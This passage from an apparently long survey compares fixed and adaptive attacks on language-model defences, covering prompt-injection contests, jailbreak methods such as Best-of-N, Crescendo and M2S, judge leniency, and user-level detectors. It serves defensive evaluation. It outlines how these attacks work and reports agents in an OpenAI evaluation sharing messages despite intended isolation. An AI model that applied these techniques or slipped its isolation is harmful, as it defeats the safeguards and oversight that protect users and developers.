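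Several of these defences barely stopped the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign held against a fixed attack and then failed against one that learns. A fixed attack may also have a low success rate for reasons unrelated to the defence. The standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to block it perfectly. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on undefended GPT-5 Mini and 49% with PIGuard, so PIGuard gave some protection, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%.

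These attacks were adaptive in both senses, because they learned during the test and the researchers also fitted them to each defence. The trained attacker had access to the methods section of the paper describing its target, and the search attack had access to the detectors' confidence scores. For MELON, the researchers separated the two kinds of adaptation. On Llama 3.3, the fixed injection succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with information about how MELON worked. Information about the defence added 19 percentage points. The other 53 came from switching to an attack that could learn, but that attack also had hundreds of queries.

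Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, since in most of their scenarios an injection couldn't change the plan.

### People and search programs

The same team ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the search attack, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

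This comparison overstates the advantage of human attackers, because many people worked on each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The participants also decided how much effort to put into each scenario.

Success rates per submission look very different. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked with no defence and 0.4% worked against MELON, though one success was enough for the attackers to reach their goal. In another scenario, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence and 23.8% worked against it with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference may reflect who took part more than the effect of the defence.

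### The designers' own retests

Some of the people who designed these defences have since published similar findings. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, who helped create PIGuard, co-authored the test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). Jinyuan Jia worked on Data Sentinel and then on *PISmith* (2026), which trained an attacker against eight prompt-injection defences and found that the best of them couldn't both resist adaptive attacks and remain useful for ordinary work. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-authored StruQ, built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues.

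AutoDojo's attacker gets much less feedback than the search attack. It plants one injection that has to work across several user requests, and receives only a count of its successes. It keeps a ranked list of its attempts, which a language model uses to infer the kind of defence present and write a new injection. The attacker does this only six times for each attack goal.

Success against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with AutoDojo. For another filter, DataFilter, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo reached only 4.6% against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues achieved 71% success on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their attacker had more feedback and a far larger budget. A defence can therefore have very different "adaptive" scores, which are hard to interpret without knowing the model, the feedback and the number of queries.

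The attack's success also depends on the user's request. When users told the agent exactly what to do, AutoDojo got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3% of the time. When they told it to follow the instructions in a document, such as a to-do list, the rate was 54.2%. In the second case, an injection can look like an ordinary item on the list, so a filter has little to detect.

Learning attacks don't always do more damage than fixed ones. Against some weak defences, AutoDojo scored below the standard injection, partly because Ma and colleagues required it to produce an attack different from all those it started with. A tester who wants the worst case has to run both kinds of attack and take the higher result.

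### Defences that held

CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that did best against learning attacks, track where information came from and prevent untrusted text from controlling important actions, so they don't depend on recognising an attack. Rewording an injection doesn't change its source, so AutoDojo made little progress against either. However, Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, and CaMeL reduced the agent's ordinary performance more than any other defence on four of the five models they tested.

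Progent limits which tools an agent may use. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's designers attacked it themselves and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. AutoDojo later reached 7.7% against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, far below its results against most filters.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Its attacker tried to extract secrets and revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A check like this is probably easier to write for a known secret than for the many kinds of harm an agent might do.

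A defence can also survive a learning attack because the attack is weak. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports low success rates for AgentVigil, a program that generates new injections from feedback about earlier ones. When Ma and colleagues gave AgentVigil and AutoDojo the same number of queries, AutoDojo did better against nearly every defence, so surviving AgentVigil is only modest evidence of robustness. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had more success with attacks designed for particular defences, and reports breaking all eight defences it tested.

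Small test sets can exaggerate how much more often adaptive attacks succeed than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed injections but failed up to 50.0% of the time against adaptive ones. However, the fixed injections were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Part of the increase in failures may therefore come from the choice of cases.

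### When there is nothing to learn from

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning need some successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* reports that PISmith and an earlier method, RL-Hammer, found no successful injections against the strongest recent models. Every attempt received a reward of zero, so the reward did not distinguish near misses from other failures. As with the hundred framings, a memory of past failures helps an attacker little when each failure provides almost no information.

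*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from giving the attacker more detailed feedback. The attack runs 16 agents in eight teams, each of which can test up to 20 injections. The agents earn partial credit for near misses and share notes, a list of the best attempts, and a database of strategies that worked before. In each of the 100 scenarios, the goal was to get the target to use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

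With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and in 34% against Gemini 4 Argon itself. Counting only the first 150 queries lowered the 34% to 13%. Three weaker Gemini models, with the same shared memory and 150-query limit, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a test that used only those attackers would have given it a perfect score.

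These figures probably overstate the danger to people using Google's products. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and most of the actions they asked for were harmless, so a model might have refused more damaging ones. In a separate test on AgentDojo tasks, they left these protections on and used a weaker attacker with 25 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing open-source attack.

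The researchers also varied whether the attacker could remember strategies across episodes. Both versions of the attack started with an empty strategy database and counted only the first 150 queries, but only one version could add to the database after each success. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, adding to the database raised the attack success rate from 9% to 39% for a weaker attacking model and from 65% to 95% for a stronger one.

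## Whether memory or the number of attempts does the damage

Kurakin and colleagues could attribute the higher success rates to their strategy database because both versions of the attack made the same number of queries. Most published comparisons don't control for the number of queries, so a reader has to estimate what success rate the same number of independent attempts would have reached.

### When more attempts stop helping

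The result of the repeated-sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, depends heavily on how p varies between goals. Suppose p is 5% for every goal. One attempt per goal reaches 5% of goals on average, and 50 attempts reach 92%. Now suppose p is 10% for half the goals and zero for the rest. One attempt per goal still reaches 5% on average, but 50 attempts reach just under 50%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

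| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every goal | 5% | 40% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9.9% for half the goals, 0.1% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 52% | 70% | 99.7% |

Below the plateau in the second row, repeated sampling would eventually reach the same goals as an attacker with memory, so memory can only reduce the number of attempts. That could still matter a lot if the service bans accounts after a few suspicious prompts. To get past the plateau, the attacker has to change the attack, and learning from failures is one way to find a change that works.

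Slow progress can look like a plateau. After 50 attempts, the third row is only two points above the second, but with 5,000 attempts the adversary reaches nearly every goal. After 100 failures in a row at one goal, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Ten thousand attempts with no memory

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how far an attacker can get without using earlier answers to choose the next attempt. Their program takes a harmful request, scrambles some of the letters, changes capitals at random and sends the result. It then tries a new random variation of the original request, and repeats this until the judge counts an answer as a success or it has made 10,000 attempts.

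On 159 requests from HarmBench, the program succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude each question once, unaltered, had worked 0.6% of the time. The program succeeded on 41% of the requests to Claude within the first 100 attempts. It also succeeded on 52% of requests against Circuit Breakers, the defence that Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker broke every time. The two tests weren't matched, but an attacker that doesn't learn can evidently still do serious damage to that defence.

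With 500 attempts per goal, altered versions of a request succeeded on 24% to 68% of goals across three models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for repeating the original wording. The point at which success plateaus therefore depends on the method of attack. If an attacker that learns gets past the point where repeated requests stall, a memoryless attacker that varied its requests more might have got past it too.

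Repetition achieves nothing if every attempt is the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that for attempts to differ, the attack has to vary its prompts, or the target or its defence has to behave randomly. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means the attempts differed, while a result close to 0 means the tester mostly repeated the same attempt.

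A better prompt can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Hughes and colleagues combined their program with many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example exchanges before the request. The program then needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to reach 74% of its goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither version kept any memory of earlier attempts, so if a learning attack needs fewer attempts than a fixed one, the reason may be better starting prompts rather than memory.

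Even the simplest memory can help, though. Prompts that had already worked did so again about 20% of the time when re-sent. If each try has that chance, an attacker who saved such a prompt would succeed within five tries about two-thirds of the time.

### Forecasting what sampling would achieve

On some models, including Claude 3 Opus, the success rate appeared to level off. Hughes and colleagues blame their grading procedure. The program stopped working on a goal as soon as the automatic judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the goal counted as a failure, even though the attack had attempts left.

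They found that a power law fitted the success rates well. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the final results with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve isn't a clean power law, and that its shape depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty. In Biroli's model, each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability e^(−E), where E measures how hard the goal is. The values of E follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so every goal has some chance of success, but a few have a tiny one. The share of goals that survive N attempts is approximately

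$$\text{Survival}(N) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-N e^{-E}\right)\right], \qquad E \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Biroli's results for two small open-weight models show how much the spread matters. The median goal was slightly easier on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on Gemma-2-9B-it, with a success chance of 6.4% per attempt against 4.8%. But difficulty varied much more on Llama, where σ was 1.89, than on Gemma, where it was 0.69. The formula therefore predicts that about 14% of goals survive 100 attempts on Llama and about 4% on Gemma. (Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each model, so these figures don't show which is safer.)

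Biroli fitted the model to 100 attempts per goal and used it to predict results for up to 10,000. The model assumes that all the attempts at a goal come from the same distribution, so it doesn't describe attacks such as PAIR, which revise their prompts. A tester could still use it to estimate what sampling alone would achieve, then compare a learning attack's results with that estimate.

### Asking again or rewriting the prompt

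Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 repeatedly, and half of the requests succeeded within 100 attempts, according to their stricter judge. By the same judge, PAIR succeeded on 8% of the requests, and a program that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on none. But PAIR could collect at most nine answers per request, and the rewriting program at most 25.

Nine repeats would have reached at least 4.5% of the 50 goals on average. Each of the 25 requests that worked had at least one successful answer among its 100, so nine answers picked at random would include a successful one at least 9% of the time. PAIR's 8% is only four goals out of 50, which is too few to show that its memory helped.

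By the same reasoning, 25 repeats would have reached at least 12.5% of goals, compared with zero for the rewriting program. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, because the judge checked only the final version from each of its five searches and may have missed earlier successes. Still, there is no sign that rewriting the prompt worked better on this model than repeating it.

### Five turns against one

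Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, attribute their attack's higher success rate over multiple turns to the way the attacker adapts to the target's replies. The attacker is a language model that reads each refusal, writes a follow-up and continues the same conversation for up to five turns. It also keeps a file of which strategies worked for use in future runs, so it has memory both within and across episodes. The attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one.

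The paper doesn't include a comparison with five separate one-turn attempts, which might have done just as well. If every goal had a 35% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Some goals are probably harder than others, which would lower that figure, but the paper gives no way to tell by how much.

Repetition can produce gains of this size in practice. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used whole scripted conversations as fixed attacks and ran each one up to ten times. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, conversations from an older collection called RedQueen succeeded 38.3% of the time in one trial, 78.1% within five and 89.0% within ten. Five trials doubled the success rate, although the attacker learned nothing between them. The rates for five and ten trials would have been 91% and 99% if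 all the conversations had been equally effective, so their chances of success clearly varied.

### Giving every attack the same budget

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks. They first ran each attack with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 messages to the target per goal. They then limited all five to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts after a failure. They also compared each attack's usual judge with a stricter rule that required all three judges in a panel to agree. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5.

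| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The smaller budget lowered X-Teaming's success rate by 25 percentage points, as scored by X-Teaming's own judge. It made almost no difference to Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation towards the forbidden request. X-Teaming normally restarts with a new strategy when one fails, and the smaller budget didn't allow this. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3% with the smaller budget, so differences of about five points may be due to chance.

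Repetition could account for everything X-Teaming gained from the larger budget. Five independent runs of ten messages would also use 50 messages. If each run had a 31.8% chance of success on every goal, at least one would succeed 85% of the time, well above the 56.6% that X-Teaming achieved. The true figure would be lower if some goals are much harder than others. The experiment can't show whether memory or the number of attempts made the difference, because cutting the budget reduced both the attempts and the feedback X-Teaming could learn from.

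### Prompts written in response to the target

Crescendo and X-Teaming write each new prompt based on the target's previous replies. The other three attacks plan their prompts before the conversation starts, although they can reword one that fails. With the limited budget and all three judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming had the two highest success rates on all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. On GPT-4o, they succeeded 67.3% and 59.8% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the next best attack.

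When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing prompts with those of the other attacks, its success rate fell substantially. They suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may do better because these attacks make more use of the target's replies. This is fairly good evidence that within-episode memory helps when budgets are equal, but the methods may differ in other ways that affect prompt quality. A more direct test would run Crescendo with and without access to the replies.

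Feedback also seems to help an attacker decide what to do after a failure. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's prompts with X-Teaming's methods for revising failed prompts and deciding when to retry or restart. With the budget controlled, the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models.

Keeping track of strategies between runs made less difference. In another experiment, two attackers made repeated full runs at the same goals. One used Crescendo's single strategy for every run and relied on random variation to produce different conversations. The other used a new strategy for each run, from a list X-Teaming had written in advance. Crescendo's prompts did well within the first few runs and X-Teaming's improved more slowly, but their success rates were eventually similar.

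In the hundred-framings example, never repeating a framing cut the average search by about half. A list of strategies gave no such advantage in this experiment, probably because a strategy that fails in one conversation can work in the next. Neither attacker used its failed runs to write better strategies, so the results don't contradict those of Kurakin and colleagues.

### How the judge changes the ranking

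On GPT-5, the choice of judge mattered as much as the budget. When each attack used its original budget and its own judge, Chain of Attack came first and Crescendo last. When all three judges had to agree on the same conversations, X-Teaming came first and Foot-In-The-Door fell from second place to last. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate on the open-weight model Llama-3-70B fell from 92.5% to 23.3%. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door normally use yes-or-no judges, which were more lenient than the five-point scale that the other attacks use.

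A lenient judge especially helps attacks that make many attempts, because each failed attempt is another chance for a wrong pass. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, and the errors are independent. An attack that never succeeds would score 1% with one attempt per goal and about 39% with 50. An attack that uses the judge's scores as feedback may score even higher, since it can learn to write prompts whose answers the judge wrongly passes.

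Nguyen and colleagues' repeated requests scored 50% with the stricter judge, 80% with a trained classifier, and 100% with the judge that looks only for refusal phrases, though some of the answers were incoherent. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated about 42%.

Song and colleagues found that no single judge was reliable for every target. When they ran their own conversations against a small DeepSeek model, the success rate was 83.3% according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. Human graders checking a sample of the answers agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge 13%. But Llama Guard marked 60% of the harmless answers in the sample as harmful. For answers from GPT-4.1-mini, the human graders agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time and with Llama Guard 79%. The ranking of two attacks can therefore change if a tester scores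 them with different judges, or even if the same judge scores them on different targets.

### What the target remembers

In a multi-turn conversation, the target also has a kind of memory, because it bases each reply on everything said so far. Reddy and colleagues suggest that long conversations weaken a model's defences. If so, part of AutoAdv's success may come from the context that builds up in the target rather than from what the attacker learns. Some attacks separate these two effects by rolling the conversation back to an earlier turn after a refusal, which removes the refusal from the target's context but still lets the attacker learn from it.

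*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks still work without this build-up. The researchers started with 537 saved conversations in which people had jailbroken a language model. They removed the model's replies and combined each person's messages into a single prompt, arranged as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short computer program. This method, called M2S for "multi-turn to single-turn", succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the target, and up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations.

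This comparison wasn't matched either. The combined M2S score takes the best result from three formats, whereas Ha and colleagues ran each original conversation once. If each format had a 70% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 97% of the time. The two extra attempts could therefore explain M2S's lead over the original conversations. Still, many of the jailbreaks evidently worked without the target's earlier replies.

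M2S doesn't show that the attacker's memory is unimportant. Its prompts are fixed, but they contain what people learned from reading a model's replies as they wrote the original messages, and the collection includes only conversations that succeeded. The ring attack in Go is also fixed and contains what the adversary learned during training, and it still worked after training had stopped.

The following table classifies these attacks by whether the attacker uses the target's replies and whether the target can see the earlier conversation.

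| | Target sees only the latest prompt | Target sees the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the replies | Best-of-N, M2S | MultiBreak |
| Attacker uses the replies | PAIR | AutoAdv, Crescendo, X-Teaming |

Comparing two attacks in the same column can show the effect of the attacker's memory, and comparing two in the same row can show the effect of the target's memory. In either case, the tester has to keep the budget, judge and prompt quality the same.

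Within the top row, Song and colleagues compared six-turn conversations with single prompts that a different program wrote for the same harmful goals. In the five categories where the single prompts did worst, the conversations did better by up to 44.8 percentage points. Each prompt and each conversation got one trial, but Song and colleagues had built their collection by generating conversations, testing them on several models and keeping those that did well. The conversations may therefore have done better because more searching went into them, rather than because they gave the target more context.

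## Competitions and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, a researcher decided what the attacker could remember. Nobody sets that limit when members of the public attack a system. They take notes, come back the next day with a better idea and try it on another target. Prize contests record much of this behaviour, and companies that run AI services see some of it in their logs.

### Two contests against AI agents

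*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in March and April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants competed for $171,800 by getting AI agents to break their own rules, such as by making an agent working as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a successor that Gray Swan ran in late 2025, which offered $40,000 in prizes and allowed only prompt injections. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action without hinting at it to the user in its final answer.

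| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

The two contests let participants use different kinds of memory. In the first, participants talked to an agent over several turns, so they could use what it had just said as well as what they had learned from earlier conversations. In the second, each episode ended after the agent took a single turn, so participants could learn only between episodes. They could read the agent's response to every attempt, but they asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts.

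A crowd of attackers can beat a model even when few of their attempts succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack in the second contest. About 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts succeeded, but participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If they had spread their attempts evenly and every scenario had been equally hard, they would have beaten it in about 30. The successes were evidently concentrated in a few scenarios, either because those were easier or because people who had found a working attack kept using variations of it. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and 8.5% of their attempts against it succeeded.

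Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives test results for newer models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the 15-attempt rate would have been 38%, so here too some goals were probably much harder than others. Against Claude Opus 5, the 15-attempt rate was 2.0%.

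According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held its prompt-injection contest five more times by August 2026. It also organised a three-week bounty for attacks on agent software in commercial use.

### How far attacks carried over

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, which turned what the participants had learned into fixed attacks. Success rates depended heavily on which model each attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much more often on weaker models. A tester who collected attacks on a weak model and replayed them on a strong one would therefore find almost no flaws in the strong model.

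The first contest showed the same pattern. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of the contest's attacks also worked on other models. Gray Swan also selected 4,700 of these attacks and replayed them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one query per scenario, and within ten queries most models did so in nearly all scenarios. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. Fixed attacks can evidently be very effective when they are recent and draw on the work of many people, though Nasr and colleagues were right to criticise tests that replay old jailbreaks. Gray Swan keeps the collection private so that developers don't tune their models to it.

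Some participants reused their own discoveries extensively. One person told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, in 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Successes against some models began rising faster around the time participants discovered templates like this one. Over the whole contest, though, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. New scenarios arrived during the contest, and the best participants may have moved on to harder targets, so any improvement from learning could have been hidden.

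Experience on other models may also have distorted the ranking in the first contest. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had already practised on the other models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate against it.

All this suggests that memory helped, but the contests had no comparison group of participants who had to start from scratch on every attempt. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the second contest's results, so the data can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of skill.

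### Scoring whole sessions

Some contests count successful players instead of attempts. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players in a ten-day contest solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, take a similar approach with an online game, Gandalf, in which a language model knows a password and the player tries to extract it. A session covers everything one player does on one level, and it ends when the player enters the right password or gives up. The researchers score a defence by combining its success against attackers with its effect on honest users:

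$$V = (1-\lambda)\Pr[\text{attacker never succeeds}] + \lambda\Pr[\text{defence never blocks an honest session}]$$

The score has one part for stopping attackers and one for honest users' experience, and the developer chooses λ, which sets how much the second part counts. A defence that blocks everything gets full marks for stopping attackers and zero for user experience. The score for stopping attackers also depends on their patience, because a player who gets bored and quits after three attempts counts as a success for the defence.

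In October and November 2024, 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts. Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks, and shuffled the order of the middle levels, each of which had a different defence. Without shuffling, the last defence would have been tested against the most experienced players. The final level combined all the middle levels' defences. Players who reached it had beaten each of those defences separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the task, got through.

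The researchers also estimated the effect of ending a session after a set number of flagged prompts. With a limit of three, the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate defences, because the players had already triggered it earlier in the session.

The game had no such limit, so this estimate comes from recorded sessions in which players had no reason to avoid raising flags. In effect, Pfister and colleagues tested a defence with memory against a fixed attack. An attacker who knew about the limit could start a new session after two flags.

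The limit also locks out some honest users, but their number is hard to estimate. The researchers had no real conversations from honest users of the game, so they built artificial ones by drawing at random from 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious. Most people's prompts are less suspicious than these, so using them overstates how many users would be locked out. But drawing each prompt independently can understate the number, because in practice the same people may set off false alarms repeatedly.

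Suppose a defence wrongly flags 1% of honest prompts and locks a user out after three flags in a 20-prompt session. If all users are equally likely to set off a false alarm, about 0.1% of sessions end in a lockout. If the false alarms instead all come from the 2% of users whose work involves suspicious-sounding topics, and half of their prompts raise a flag, nearly all of these users are locked out and the overall share rises to about 2%.

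A defence can also make the service worse without blocking anything. Instructions to protect the password shortened the model's answers to ordinary requests, and stronger instructions shortened them more.

### A malware contest from 2020

Contest organisers were testing defences with memory before language models became common targets. In *Against All Odds*, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) describe their winning entry in a Microsoft contest on detecting malicious Windows programs. Each defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware and raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless files. Five attackers then tried to disguise 50 malicious programs without stopping them from working. From each defence, they learned only whether it had classified a file as malicious.

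The winning system stored files it had judged malicious and rejected new files that closely resembled them. Blacklight stores every image it receives, but Quiring and colleagues decided against storing every file because harmless files that resembled each other might have set off false alarms.

Of the working disguised programs that beat at least one of the three defences, 23% beat the winning system, compared with 58% and 94% for the other two. These figures exclude programs that failed against all three, so they aren't success rates for all attacks.

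It is also unclear how much the stored files helped, because the system combined them with several classifiers and other checks. The files may have had little effect on the most successful attacking team, which got all 50 programs past the system with only 741 queries. That team had first tested its disguises on its own classifiers, where the defence couldn't see them.

### Tasks split over several conversations

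An attacker can also ask a series of harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a threat report by Nimmo and colleagues (2025). People applying for remote jobs under false identities asked a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might. The developer had to look across many users' activity to find the fraud.

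Intentions can be hard to infer from logs, however. Brown and colleagues also mention a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the law on fireworks. He may have split up his request to avoid a refusal, or just asked what he wanted to know.

One benchmark measures how much splitting a task helps an attacker. The attacker has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. It divides a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, sends each part to the strong model and has the weak model combine the answers. In the basic version, the attacker writes all the parts in advance, so it needs memory to assemble the answers but not to choose its next question.

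This test is useful only if the questions are too hard for the weak model alone and the strong model refuses them. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity to make them more harmful. They kept questions that several capable models with fewer restrictions answered the same way, that Claude Sonnet models refused, and that weak models usually got wrong. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

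The table shows how often each kind of attack got the right answer to the biology questions. Each attack could query the strong model up to 12 times per question. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods, including PAIR and Crescendo.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Best splitting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
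| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

On GPT-5, PAIR and Crescendo each succeeded only about 13% of the time, although both adapt to the target's replies. An attack with better questions can therefore beat one that makes more use of feedback on the same budget. Splitting had no such advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

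The gap in scores between asking questions directly and splitting them overstates how much the attacker gains. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores below chance, while the weak model alone scores close to chance.

### Watching users instead of prompts

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise these attacks. They trained Llama Guard on examples and measured how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It did so 89% of the time for jailbreaks and 76% for split questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

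A later version of the detector remembers each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they are. A memory that holds only the latest prompts is easy to defeat, because an attacker can push out the harmful ones by asking many harmless questions. With the added memory, the detector's score rose from 76% to 79% when Llama Guard judged the stored prompts, and from 71% to 86% when Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, judged them. Mixing in harmless questions still made false alarms much more common.

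Even a better detector could flag far more honest users than attackers. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a detector catches 80% of attackers but also flags 1% of honest users. It would flag about 125 honest users for each attacker it caught.

The user-level tests also assume that the service can link all of a person's sessions. An attacker can get around this by sending each part of a question from a different account. Switching accounts also works against the early image-query detectors.

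Threat reports can't show how well these tactics work because they describe only people the developer caught. They omit attackers who stayed hidden and contain little about those who gave up after a refusal. If many of the people in such reports had reworded refused requests, that might be because rewording works or just because it makes attackers easier to catch.

Records of failed attacks are rarer. Willison (2026) discusses a public prompt-injection challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 2,000. Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

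### Memory that nobody planned

Testers can be wrong about an attacker's memory even when they run the experiment themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents therefore had a shared memory that the testers assumed didn't exist. Because an agent could use what others had discovered, its result didn't show what it could do alone, and the testers couldn't treat the runs as independent attempts.

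## How to build a test suite with both kinds of adversary

The agents in OpenAI's evaluation had a shared memory that nobody had planned for. To avoid such surprises, a tester can decide in advance what each adversary may remember, then add one kind of memory at a time. If a defence starts to fail when the only change is a new kind of memory for the adversary, that memory is the likely cause.

### Five steps

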